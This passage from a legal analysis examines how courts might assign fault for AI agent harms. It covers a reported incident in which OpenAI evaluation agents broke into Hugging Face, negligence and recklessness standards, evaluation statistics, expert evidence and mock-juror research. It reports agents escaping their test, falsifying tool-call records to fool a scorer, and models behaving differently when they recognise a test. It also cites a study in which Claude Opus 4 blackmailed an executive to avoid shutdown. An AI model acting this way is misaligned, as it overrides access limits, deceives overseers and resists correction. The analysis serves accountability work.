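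Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence that a defence lawyer would use. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them. Most transcripts were missing small pieces. OpenAI chose the period under review and could redact non-public information, though the researchers wrote that, apart from removals noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own staff. METR, the research organisation where two of the researchers work, thinks a full investigation needs complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the model, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

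The agents had also falsified some of the records. The researchers found tool calls with fake commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. The examples were small, obvious experiments in which the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI reported that none of the falsification attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different logs, but a judge would want to know which ones OpenAI was producing. The transcripts would probably still reach a jury because the threshold for authentication is low. To persuade jurors, a claimant should match the transcripts against logs the agents could not alter, such as Hugging Face's.

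Those falsifications would not justify an adverse inference against OpenAI. Rule 37(e) allows that inference only if a party to the lawsuit intended to keep evidence from its opponent, and the agents made the falsifications before OpenAI knew it had harmed anyone. The parties are more likely to dispute OpenAI's clean-up. On 20 July its staff deleted accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems, which can erase evidence. They had good reason to hurry, but a court would ask whether they had copied the systems first. OpenAI kept the prototype's weights in restricted storage, so a court could still order a replay.

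Cost is another obstacle. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although it made mistakes and was one of the models under investigation. Over six days they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The same bill would equal a tenth of Orrin's claim.

### Intent under the hacking statute

By early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI was at fault, but the public record is detailed enough to test each level of fault, starting with the intent that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires. A person who did what the agents did would probably have broken that law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, but nobody directed the agents to do it.

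Cohen and colleagues think one provision would avoid this problem. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage" by doing so. They argue that OpenAI could have been reckless to run a capable hacking model with reduced safeguards and even a restricted link to the outside world. But recklessness in this provision applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI's staff meant the agents to stay inside the test.

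The cited precedents do not close that gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread through university and government computers and crashed many of them. He had not intended the crashes, but he had written the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the company had deliberately sent a software update to its customers' cars, whereas OpenAI had not deliberately sent anything to Hugging Face.

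An August 2026 ruling makes it harder to attribute intent to AI agents themselves. Amazon had sued Perplexity over an AI shopping assistant that used Amazon's website on customers' behalf. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant was a tool. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the user had accessed Amazon, because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, had contacted it. ZwillGen, another law firm, infers that an AI agent cannot have intent under the Act.

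OpenAI cannot point to a user in this way, because its own test launched the agents and no customer was involved. The ruling leaves open whether a developer "accesses" a computer when its own systems make contact. Even if the developer does, a claimant must still show that a person had the required intent. OpenAI says no one there knew of the attack until a week after it ended. The missing evidence is therefore the exact prompt and the staff's messages from 8 to 13 July. A message showing that someone watched the agents enter Hugging Face and let them continue would greatly change the case, but nothing public suggests that one exists. The bill from Hawley and Murphy would avoid the issue by basing liability on whether the developer had set reasonable limits.

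### Recklessness

The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue is the most useful fact for a claimant trying to prove recklessness. Staff had seen agents take unauthorised actions inside OpenAI's network. But it is unclear from the published account whether the staff on call considered the risk to strangers, as distinct from the risk to OpenAI's own network. The late-May team had seen behaviour that came closer to endangering strangers, because agents had already reached the internet.

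OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realise that the message board existed or how significant it was. If so, the knowledge was spread across the company, and a court that followed the *Science Applications* decision would not combine it to find a guilty state of mind. OpenAI also responded to the July alert with precautions, which is some evidence that it was not indifferent. A claimant would do better under the *Restatement*'s definition of recklessness, since the people who restarted the evaluations arguably had reason to know about the earlier warnings.

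The key document is the approval to resume testing on 7 July, along with any warnings its author had received. It could help either side. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment, their containment measures and who approved a test, because this record can defeat a claim of recklessness. But if the approval mentioned that agents had already reached the internet twice and gave no reason to think they couldn't do so again, it would be the claimant's strongest evidence.

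### Negligence

The case for negligence is much stronger, and most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The company already used software to check models' reasoning for signs of trouble in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It concedes that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but used "could have" in the technical report published the same day. Lawyers would argue over the difference, because "should" comes close to admitting a lack of reasonable care. The hearsay rule does not stop a claimant from using a company's own statements against it. Several appeals courts have also held that the bar on evidence of later repairs does not cover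 an investigation into what went wrong.

OpenAI would answer that the agents used previously unknown flaws and that these judgements rely on hindsight. It has a good point about the monitoring software, because it used what it learned from the attack to improve that software, and the version available in July might have missed the signs. A claimant would also have to show that staff would have acted on the alert in time, which is harder because they received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI might be reluctant to use this defence, since it would have to argue that its staff would have ignored another warning. In a California court, AB 316 would prevent it from arguing that the models had acted autonomously.

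Hugging Face could have more trouble proving damage than breach in a negligence claim. It found no tampering with its public models or datasets, so most of its losses may be the cost of investigating and rebuilding. Many courts would treat that cost as pure economic loss and refuse to compensate it in negligence. The hacking statute expressly counts the cost of responding to an attack as a loss, so damage would be easier to prove under the statute, although fault would be harder to prove.

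To finish proving breach, Hugging Face would need records showing why OpenAI left these evaluations unmonitored. If an engineer had proposed monitoring them and a manager had refused in order to save computing power, a jury could weigh that saving against the risk. If nobody had considered monitoring them, Hugging Face would have to show that a careful developer would have, which depends on what other developers were doing in July 2026. To prove causation, Hugging Face would also need to run the July version of the monitoring software on the preserved transcripts and see when the first alert appeared.

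## Safety evaluations and expert testimony as proof of reasonable care

To win in negligence, Orrin must show that a reasonably careful developer would have taken some precaution that Halden didn't take. Proving exactly what Halden's agent did, down to the command that overwrote the firmware, isn't enough. Legislators have mostly left courts to decide which precautions are reasonable, so lawyers argue from cost estimates, other companies' practices, published standards and the developer's own promises. Safety evaluations are often the best evidence of how likely the harm was, but jurors will usually need an expert to explain them.

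### Weighing a precaution against the risk

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Keeping someone aboard during working hours would have cost little, and a drifting barge could do great damage in a crowded harbour, so the court held the owner partly responsible.

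Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is useful to compare what a precaution costs with the harm it would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that Orrin argues Halden should have blocked its agent from passing any login page without credentials. The block would cost $1 million a year, including the value of the legitimate tasks it interrupted, and would stop four-fifths of break-ins. Customers run ten million tasks a year, and an average break-in does $50,000 of damage, far less than Orrin suffered. The block is worth its cost if the agent would otherwise break in more than 25 times a year, or more than once in every 400,000 tasks.

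If the true rate is one in 100,000, the block prevents $4 million of damage a year, and Halden was careless to omit it. If the rate is one in two million, it prevents only $200,000, and Halden was right to leave it out.

Judges rarely give jurors this formula and usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. But lawyers can use it to decide which facts to look for. Halden's engineers may have estimated the cost of a block before the release, and victims' records show how much damage break-ins do. The probability is the hardest number to find, and lawyers would naturally look for it in Halden's evaluations.

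### Custom and technical standards

Orrin could avoid much of this arithmetic by showing that other developers already used such a block, since their practice would suggest that it was known and affordable. Halden could argue the reverse if nobody used one, but Hand limited that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm because neither had a working radio to receive the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Hand held the owners liable. He wrote that a whole industry may lag behind, and that some precautions are so essential that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

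In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) survey a fairly small set of reported cases and find that following an industry standard still almost never settles a case, and that breaking one is rarely enough for liability by itself. They also give a reason to trust AI customs less than most. A custom deserves weight because it reflects what an industry has learned from experience, and AI developers have had little time to learn.

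Choi suggests that AI may be better suited to the customary-care standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers. The law treats a doctor who follows a recognised minority school of medicine as careful, even if most doctors strongly disagree with the treatment. Choi argues that this standard would leave room for different approaches while experts disagree, and that experts would have to testify about what the industry actually does. Developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

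Hurwitz and Lu think courts may be less willing to presume that whatever AI companies do is reasonable, because AI engineering, unlike medicine, is not a licensed profession that can discipline its members. There are also few frontier developers. If four companies make up the field, any one of them could describe its own habits as a school of thought, and victims would have trouble finding enough other practitioners to contradict it.

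Formal standards are not specific enough to fill the gap. The main candidates are the federal government's AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that companies can be certified against. Both describe how a company should organise its risk management, but neither specifies how many times to test an agent against login pages. Halden could therefore be certified under the ISO standard and still have skipped the test that mattered to Orrin.

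The date of a standard matters too. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that a 1975 engineering standard could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer lift design had been feasible. If a standards body publishes a test for intrusive agents in 2027, Orrin could use it to argue that Halden could have run such a test in 2026, but would need other evidence that Halden should have thought of it.

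Standards can also affect a case without defining reasonable care. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally refuse punitive damages against companies that complied with standards. In *Benavides*, Tesla wanted to cite an industry scale of driving automation to show that its system required a driver's full attention. The plaintiffs thought this would unfairly prejudice the jury, but the judge allowed it.

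### Safety statutes and the developer's own promises

A plaintiff has less to prove if the defendant broke a safety statute. Under negligence per se, the violation itself can establish breach if the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. Driving at night without lights is a standard example. In California, the violation creates a presumption of carelessness that the defendant can rebut.

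Orrin would struggle to use SB 53 this way, because the legislature aimed to prevent catastrophes and Orrin's loss was $4 million. Even the victims of a catastrophe would have to connect the violation to their injuries. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court refused to let jurors infer negligence from a practitioner's lack of a medical licence, because an unlicensed person can still treat a patient carefully. A developer that only published its safety framework late could make a similar argument. That argument would be weaker for a developer that skipped an intrusion test promised in its framework, because its violation is more like that of the driver without lights.

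Courts treat statutory requirements as a minimum, so a developer that complies with a statute can still be found negligent unless the legislature provides otherwise.

Halden's framework could help Orrin even where SB 53 does not apply. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a truck without a working reversing alarm backed over a police officer and killed him. The company's own safety policy required the alarm, and Massachusetts' highest court let jurors consider the breach of that policy as evidence of negligence. Orrin could likewise offer a skipped intrusion test as evidence of negligence.

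Courts are less willing to treat a company's policy as a legal promise to strangers. They usually require proof that the victim relied on the policy or that the company's conduct increased the risk. Orrin had probably never read Halden's framework, so Orrin should offer it as evidence of breach rather than as a promise.

Companies may respond by promising less. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, warns companies that plaintiffs can present a public commitment to best practices as a duty the company failed to meet. Och recommends realistic policies that companies can show their staff follow. That is good advice for an honest company, but it could encourage vague promises, as SB 53 could.

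Courts could instead examine the product. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This would suit a case in which the developer had no filter for destructive commands. It would help less when a filter existed but failed, because the jury would still need to know how carefully the developer had tested it.

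### One evaluation report, two readings

Now suppose Halden did run its intrusion test before release. Its testers sent the agent to login pages 3,000 times, and it never broke in. Both sides would want the jury to see the test report.

| What the report records | How Halden would use it | How Orrin would use it |
|---|---|---|
| No break-ins in 3,000 trials | The company looked for this danger and found no sign of it | Halden foresaw the danger, and 3,000 trials are too few for a product that runs ten million tasks a year |
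| When told to break in, the agent succeeded 60 percent of the time | Having a skill is different from using it uninvited | Halden knew how much damage the agent could do if it ever tried |
| In 90 transcripts, the agent remarked that the site looked like a test | That is only 3 percent of the trials | The agent may behave well only when it suspects a test |
| The testers used a version from three weeks before release | The later changes were minor | Nobody tested the agent that attacked Orrin |
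| The testers asked for two more weeks | Managers considered the request and gave reasons for refusing | Managers knew that the testing was incomplete |

The report makes it very hard for Halden to claim that nobody could have foreseen a break-in, since companies rarely test for dangers they haven't thought of. This legal risk is one of the things that may discourage a developer from testing at all.

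Halden can use the report to prove that the agent rarely breaks in, or to prove only that its staff acted carefully. The first use requires a test that reliably measures how often the agent breaks in. For the second, the test need not have been accurate, as long as it was reasonable to trust it at the time. A company that relied in good faith on a sound test may have taken reasonable care even if the test missed a danger.

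### What 3,000 clean trials prove

If the agent breaks in with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no break-ins in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, so 0.1 percent is called the 95 percent upper limit on p. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit. At a rate of 0.1 percent, 100 million uses would produce about 100,000 break-ins.

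The true rate could be well below the upper limit, or even zero. Orrin carries the burden of persuasion and cannot prove that the agent was dangerous just by showing that the test was too small to prove it safe. But Halden can't use the test to prove that break-ins are rare enough to ignore. Halden would need about three million trials without a break-in to lower the limit to one in a million.

Experts could draw very different conclusions from the same result. Orrin's expert might find that the testers built only 30 login pages and ran the agent 100 times on each. If the agent does the same thing every time it sees a given page, Halden has tested only 30 cases, and the upper limit is about 9.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

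Halden's expert might answer that every trial put the agent in front of a vulnerable login page, but only one customer task in 1,000 leads to such a page. If the 3,000 trials were independent, the limit would fall from one break-in per 1,000 tasks to one per million. Halden could then expect at most ten break-ins a year. The block would cost $1 million and prevent at most $400,000 of damage, so leaving it out would look reasonable.

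The jury would therefore need to know how often customers' tasks lead to vulnerable login pages, which the evaluation report doesn't include. Halden's usage logs could provide an estimate, so Orrin should request them along with the report.

A careful developer might install the block instead of testing further. The block is worth its cost if the agent breaks in more than once in 400,000 tasks, and ruling out that rate by testing ordinary tasks would take about 1.2 million trials without a break-in. At $2 a trial, the testing would cost $2.4 million, more than twice the annual cost of the block. Orrin could therefore argue that Halden should have installed the block without waiting for proof of danger.

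### Skill, tendency and artificial tests

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers ask or push it to, while a tendency evaluation measures what it does without that instruction. Orrin mainly needs evidence of tendency, because nobody told the agent to break in. Evidence of capability would help Halden more if it showed that the agent could not exploit the flaw at all, but that is becoming harder to argue as models get better at hacking.

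A model may also fail a capability test because the testers did too little to draw out its abilities, for example by giving it poor tools, too little time or only one try. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of its gpt-oss models to be dangerous in biology and hacking, then measured its capabilities, before releasing the models' weights in August 2025. The retrained model still scored below o3, which OpenAI had already released without publishing its weights. A plaintiff could cite this study to show that thorough testing was feasible by 2025. A smaller developer could reply that it lacked OpenAI's money and staff.

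Tendency tests have a different weakness, because models can often recognise them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one sample from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test sample as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group.

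A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It did so in 55.1 percent of runs when it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent when it said it was being tested. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the model's belief caused the difference, but it gives Orrin a good reason to ask whether Halden checked for the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could hardly claim afterwards to be unaware of the risk.

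Developers also sometimes test one version and release another. In April 2025, Meta raised its ranking on a popular chatbot leaderboard with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. Even a model with identical weights can behave differently when its instructions and software change, as OpenAI found when it measured how often its models would attack infrastructure with and without ChatGPT's usual setup. Orrin can easily check for a mismatch by comparing the version and settings in the test report with those in the logs from the night of the attack.

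Passing every formal test may not prove reasonable care if people noticed a problem before release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its formal evaluations and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked flattery. In a lawsuit, the testers' comments could be more useful than the test scores because they would show that somebody had noticed behaviour the tests missed.

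### Getting an expert before the jury

An expert who explains these results must meet the requirements of Federal Rule of Evidence 702. Judges apply it with the help of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which the Supreme Court suggested asking:

- whether anyone can test the expert's method, and has done so;
- whether other specialists have reviewed it;
- how often it gives wrong answers, and what standards control its use;
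- whether the field generally accepts it.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this approach to engineers and other experts who are not scientists. Judges need not use every item on the list, but they must decide for themselves whether the expert's method is reliable. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the committee amended Rule 702 in 2023 partly because many courts had been leaving that decision to juries.

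Safety evaluations are reasonably testable if the expert can run the model again. Error rates are a bigger problem, because researchers seldom know how many dangerous models a test would miss. One way to find out is to plant a known flaw in a model and see who finds it. Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which four teams examined a model it had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not.

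That experiment involved only one model and four teams, so it can't provide a reliable error rate. But it does support asking for more access than customers get. If Orrin's expert can only send prompts to Halden's public service, Halden may attack the expert's conclusions as guesswork, even though Halden caused that weakness by refusing access. Orrin should ask the judge for access before the expert writes a report.

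Citing a standard doesn't make an opinion reliable. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond Corp.* (2001), a judge excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards but never applied them. Other courts have accepted an "equivalent" standard when no standard covered the product exactly, and left jurors to decide how much weight to give it. Orrin's expert might use an established method for testing ordinary software against intruders, if the expert explained why it also suits an agent that chooses its own steps.

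Rule 702 allows people to qualify as experts through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so Orrin's expert need not have built a frontier model. A security researcher could explain how the agent exploited the login flaw, and a statistician could explain why 3,000 trials proved so little. Orrin would have more trouble finding someone to explain what careful developers do before a release. Most people with direct experience of that work are employed by developers or depend on them for access, funding or future jobs. Former employees may also have signed confidentiality agreements.

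Judges usually let jurors decide how much a financial connection should count against an expert, so Halden can call its own engineers. Orrin can question them about their shares in the company and require Halden's testers to testify about what they did. Witnesses on the industry's normal practice could include an academic, a former tester from another developer, or an evaluator who has worked with several companies. An outside auditor with no stake in the case would be better still.

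### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

Developers often use one model to grade the transcripts of another, because there are too many for people to read. If an expert relies on those grades, Rule 702 requires the expert to show that the grading was reliable, for instance by having people check a random sample. It is less clear what happens if an employee with no relevant expertise brings a printout of the grades to court.

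A proposed Federal Rule 707 would have closed this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The judiciary's Standing Committee approved it for public comment in June 2025. The evidence committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Many people thought "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also called the rule too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

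In May 2026, the evidence committee decided not to move forward. It prepared a narrower draft that covers only AI and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft's explanatory note suggests asking whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have access to it. The draft has no legal force, but these would be good questions to ask about any safety evaluation.

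No version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 can take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

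Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. In the abstract of his article, quoted in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, he notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Under his proposal, courts could use the hearsay rule's existing exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. But Furman writes that the rule probably doesn't fit AI, because it exists to allow cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine.

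Under Bellin's approach, Orrin could still offer the agent's reasoning text to show what Halden's staff would have noticed if they had read it, but might need an exception to use the text as proof that the agent lacked permission to enter. The log of commands should be easier to use, because it records what the agent did and contains no opinions.

### Safety fixes made after the harm

Suppose Halden installs the login block a week after the attack. Jurors might take this as an admission that it should have done so earlier, but Rule 407, the bar on evidence of later improvements, prevents Orrin from using the block that way. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs, and it also reduces one source of hindsight bias.

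Orrin can use the block as evidence for other purposes, such as proving that it was feasible if Halden's expert testifies that nobody could have built one. Halden's lawyers will therefore probably accept that the block was possible and argue that it seemed too expensive for such a small risk. Orrin would then need Halden's earlier cost estimates, which the rule does not exclude.

Frequent updates complicate the timing. If Halden built the block after an incident in April but had not switched it on for every customer when the agent attacked Orrin in May, the rule would not protect Halden, because it made the fix before Orrin was injured. Most federal appeals courts also apply the rule only to the defendant's own fixes, so Orrin could show that a rival installed a block in June, although Halden would object that the rival had learned from the attack on Orrin.

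### Whether OpenAI's new practices set a custom

OpenAI made two decisions in autumn 2026 that plaintiffs may cite against other developers. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a new requirement for safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to use within the company, and again before release.

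OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading developer can hold back a major model because of how it behaves in tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so a rival would have trouble arguing that a similar delay would ruin it. But one company's decisions are not an industry custom, and OpenAI may have set a higher standard than the law requires. Outsiders also cannot tell how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed the tests.

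Safety cases could become more important if other developers adopt them. A jury given only a list of test scores may not know why the company thought they were good enough, whereas a safety case should include the reason. If Halden argued in its safety case that its agent would not attack strangers because it had passed 3,000 trials, Orrin's expert could challenge that inference directly. If other companies routinely covered intrusive behaviour in their safety cases and Halden did not, Orrin would have good evidence that Halden had ignored a custom.

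These practices would help Hugging Face much less in a claim over the July 2026 intrusion. OpenAI adopted them afterwards, so Rule 407 would probably prevent Hugging Face from using them to prove OpenAI's negligence. A company attacked by an AI agent in 2027 would not have this problem. It could use the practices against OpenAI if OpenAI had failed to follow them, or against another developer as evidence of what was feasible.

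### The defence that standards were unsettled

Halden's most natural defence is that nobody had agreed what a careful developer should do. Och expects defendants to argue that no settled industry standards existed at the time, that they followed prevailing practices, and that plaintiffs are judging them with hindsight. Much of this is true, since developers had no agreed number of trials, no common pass mark and no reliable way to stop a model from recognising a test. If a jury punished Halden for running 3,000 trials instead of 30,000, it might be enforcing a standard it had just invented.

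Orrin would answer that the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* had no settled standard either. Orrin doesn't need a settled standard if the danger was serious and the precaution was cheap and already available. It also doesn't have to prove that Halden could have predicted this exact attack. Och notes that courts often ask only whether a reasonable company should have anticipated the general type of risk and taken proportionate steps against it. Plaintiffs can also argue that the lack of an outside standard is a reason to look at the company's own policies.

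The defence should therefore work better when the parties dispute how much testing was enough than when the developer ran no test or ignored the result. It is also weaker when the developer took the same precaution elsewhere. OpenAI could argue that no industry standard required it to monitor hacking evaluations in July 2026. But it was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents with similar software, so it would have to explain why agents it had told to hack needed less supervision.

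## Experiments on how jurors judge fault

Even with complete records and a good expert, Orrin would need jurors who can apply the legal standard. Researchers cannot rerun real trials, so they test this ability with mock jurors, who read or hear an invented case and give a verdict. Mock jurors separate deliberate harm from carelessness quite well, but they have trouble with the levels of fault in between.

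### Blaming the AI system itself

In the most relevant experiment, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 American adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked book manuscript, and an agent that deleted business files.

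Participants first learned a simplified test of fault, covering lack of care, causation and foreseeability. They then divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. Next, the researchers explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. Finally, the researchers taught them how fault shares affect compensation, and an on-screen calculator showed how much each party would pay.

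Thirty-six percent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they had to remove its share, they often gave part of it to someone other than the company. The victim's or user's share rose in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Some of the increase is expected, because every remaining share rises if the proportions between them stay the same. But in 26 answers, the victim's or user's share rose by more than it would have if those proportions had stayed the same.

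Three participants gave the same first answer in the manuscript case, assigning 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The table applies their second answers to Orrin's $4 million loss, assuming each defendant pays only its own share.

| What the participant did with the AI's 15 percent | Orrin | Halden | Customer | Halden pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $2.2m |
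| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $1.9m |
| Moved blame towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $1.2m |

Jurors who agreed completely at first could therefore differ by $1 million. California's AB 316 stops Halden from arguing that its agent acted autonomously, but jurors may still believe that it did. A judge could tell them to treat the agent's share of the fault as Halden's, much as the law holds employers liable for their employees' conduct, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

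Participants seldom changed their minds about fault after learning the legal consequences. Some learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who is half at fault. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Together, the threshold rules increased the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 7.6. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself.

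The few participants who moved the company's share across the threshold rarely admitted why. One raised it from 10 percent to 51, exactly the point at which the company could have to pay for the user's fault as well. The participant justified this by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript was safe, although the case description included no such assurance.

The experiment could easily have missed a larger effect. Some states deny compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault. Of the 58 answers from participants who learned that rule, only 14 had initially put the victim's share of fault between 1 and 20 percent, where a small change would have allowed the victim to recover compensation. The researchers also reminded all participants of their earlier answers, which probably encouraged them to keep those answers. In a 2012 study of real verdicts, Best and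 Donohue found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 percent of the fault where doing so would end the claim, though differences between states could also explain that pattern.

### Telling recklessness from knowledge

The participants in that experiment only had to recognise carelessness. Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, tested the higher levels of fault in ten experiments with 1,326 Americans. They wrote 150 three-sentence stories in which a man called John causes harm, for example by leaving planks on a trail where cyclists then crash. Each story had five versions, which differed only in the sentence that revealed John's state of mind. Each person in the main experiments read thirty stories and never saw two versions of the same one.

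In one experiment, 201 people matched stories about a character named John to legal definitions. They were right 78 percent of the time when John acted on purpose and 88 percent when he was blameless, but only 50 percent when he acted knowingly, 48 percent when he was negligent and 40 percent when he was reckless. Guessing would have been right about 20 percent of the time. Nine criminal law professors who sorted all the stories got 84 percent right.

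Those are poor results for such an easy version of the task, since the stories practically stated John's state of mind, for example that he was aware of a substantial risk and chose to ignore it. Jurors in Orrin's case would have to infer the same thing from a test report and a manager's reply.

Other participants rated how much John deserved to be punished, from 0 to 9. They punished purpose most, negligence less and blameless conduct least, as the Model Penal Code's drafters expected. But their ratings for knowledge and recklessness differed significantly in only six of the thirty sets of events, and in one of those six they punished recklessness more. Showing them the definitions once did not help, nor did keeping the definitions on the screen or letting them practise sorting first.

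Older studies disagree. In 1992, Severance and colleagues found that 46 students could reliably distinguish only the two extremes, intent and negligence, and that jury instructions made no difference. Robinson and Darley's participants did much better a few years later, but each saw every version of a story side by side, which made the differences obvious. Shen and colleagues avoided such side-by-side comparisons because real jurors judge only one case.

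The wording may have caused part of the confusion. Many of the reckless stories described John as deciding to take the risk or not caring about it, which could make him seem worse than when he merely knew what would happen. In a follow-up, *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) tested rewritten definitions and new descriptions of recklessness.

The kind of knowledge matters too. The 2011 stories were about whether John knew what his actions would cause. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther et al., 2018) studied knowledge of existing facts, such as whether a briefcase contains drugs. It found that people with little or no training applied the Code's categories largely as its drafters had assumed. But participants tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment even where the law usually requires knowledge.

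Jurors could therefore probably apply a ban on knowingly false safety statements, like the one New York dropped from its RAISE Act, because they would have to decide whether somebody knew that the tests were unfinished. They would have more trouble deciding whether Halden knew that its agent would damage strangers' servers. In either case, some jurors might find knowledge when the evidence showed only that a manager had ignored a risk.

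This limits what better evidence can achieve. Suppose the victims of a catastrophe had to prove recklessness, as Illinois SB 3444 could have required. Suppose also that they had every relevant message and nobody disputed what the developer's managers had read, but only seven juries in ten would call the developer's conduct reckless. More documents could not raise the victims' chance of proving fault above 70 percent. Some juries would also make the opposite mistake and call ordinary carelessness reckless, so careful record-keeping would not fully protect the developer either.

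Legislators can avoid the hardest distinction, between actual knowledge and recklessness, by giving both the same legal effect. The False Claims Act defines knowledge to include recklessness, so a juror who confuses the two reaches the same verdict. Jurors must still separate recklessness from carelessness under the Act, which the 2011 participants also found difficult.

### Judging precautions after an accident

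Negligence avoids these labels, but jurors must decide what was reasonable before the accident while knowing that it happened. People who know an event happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) used a half-hour recording and slides to measure this bias in 76 Stanford undergraduates.

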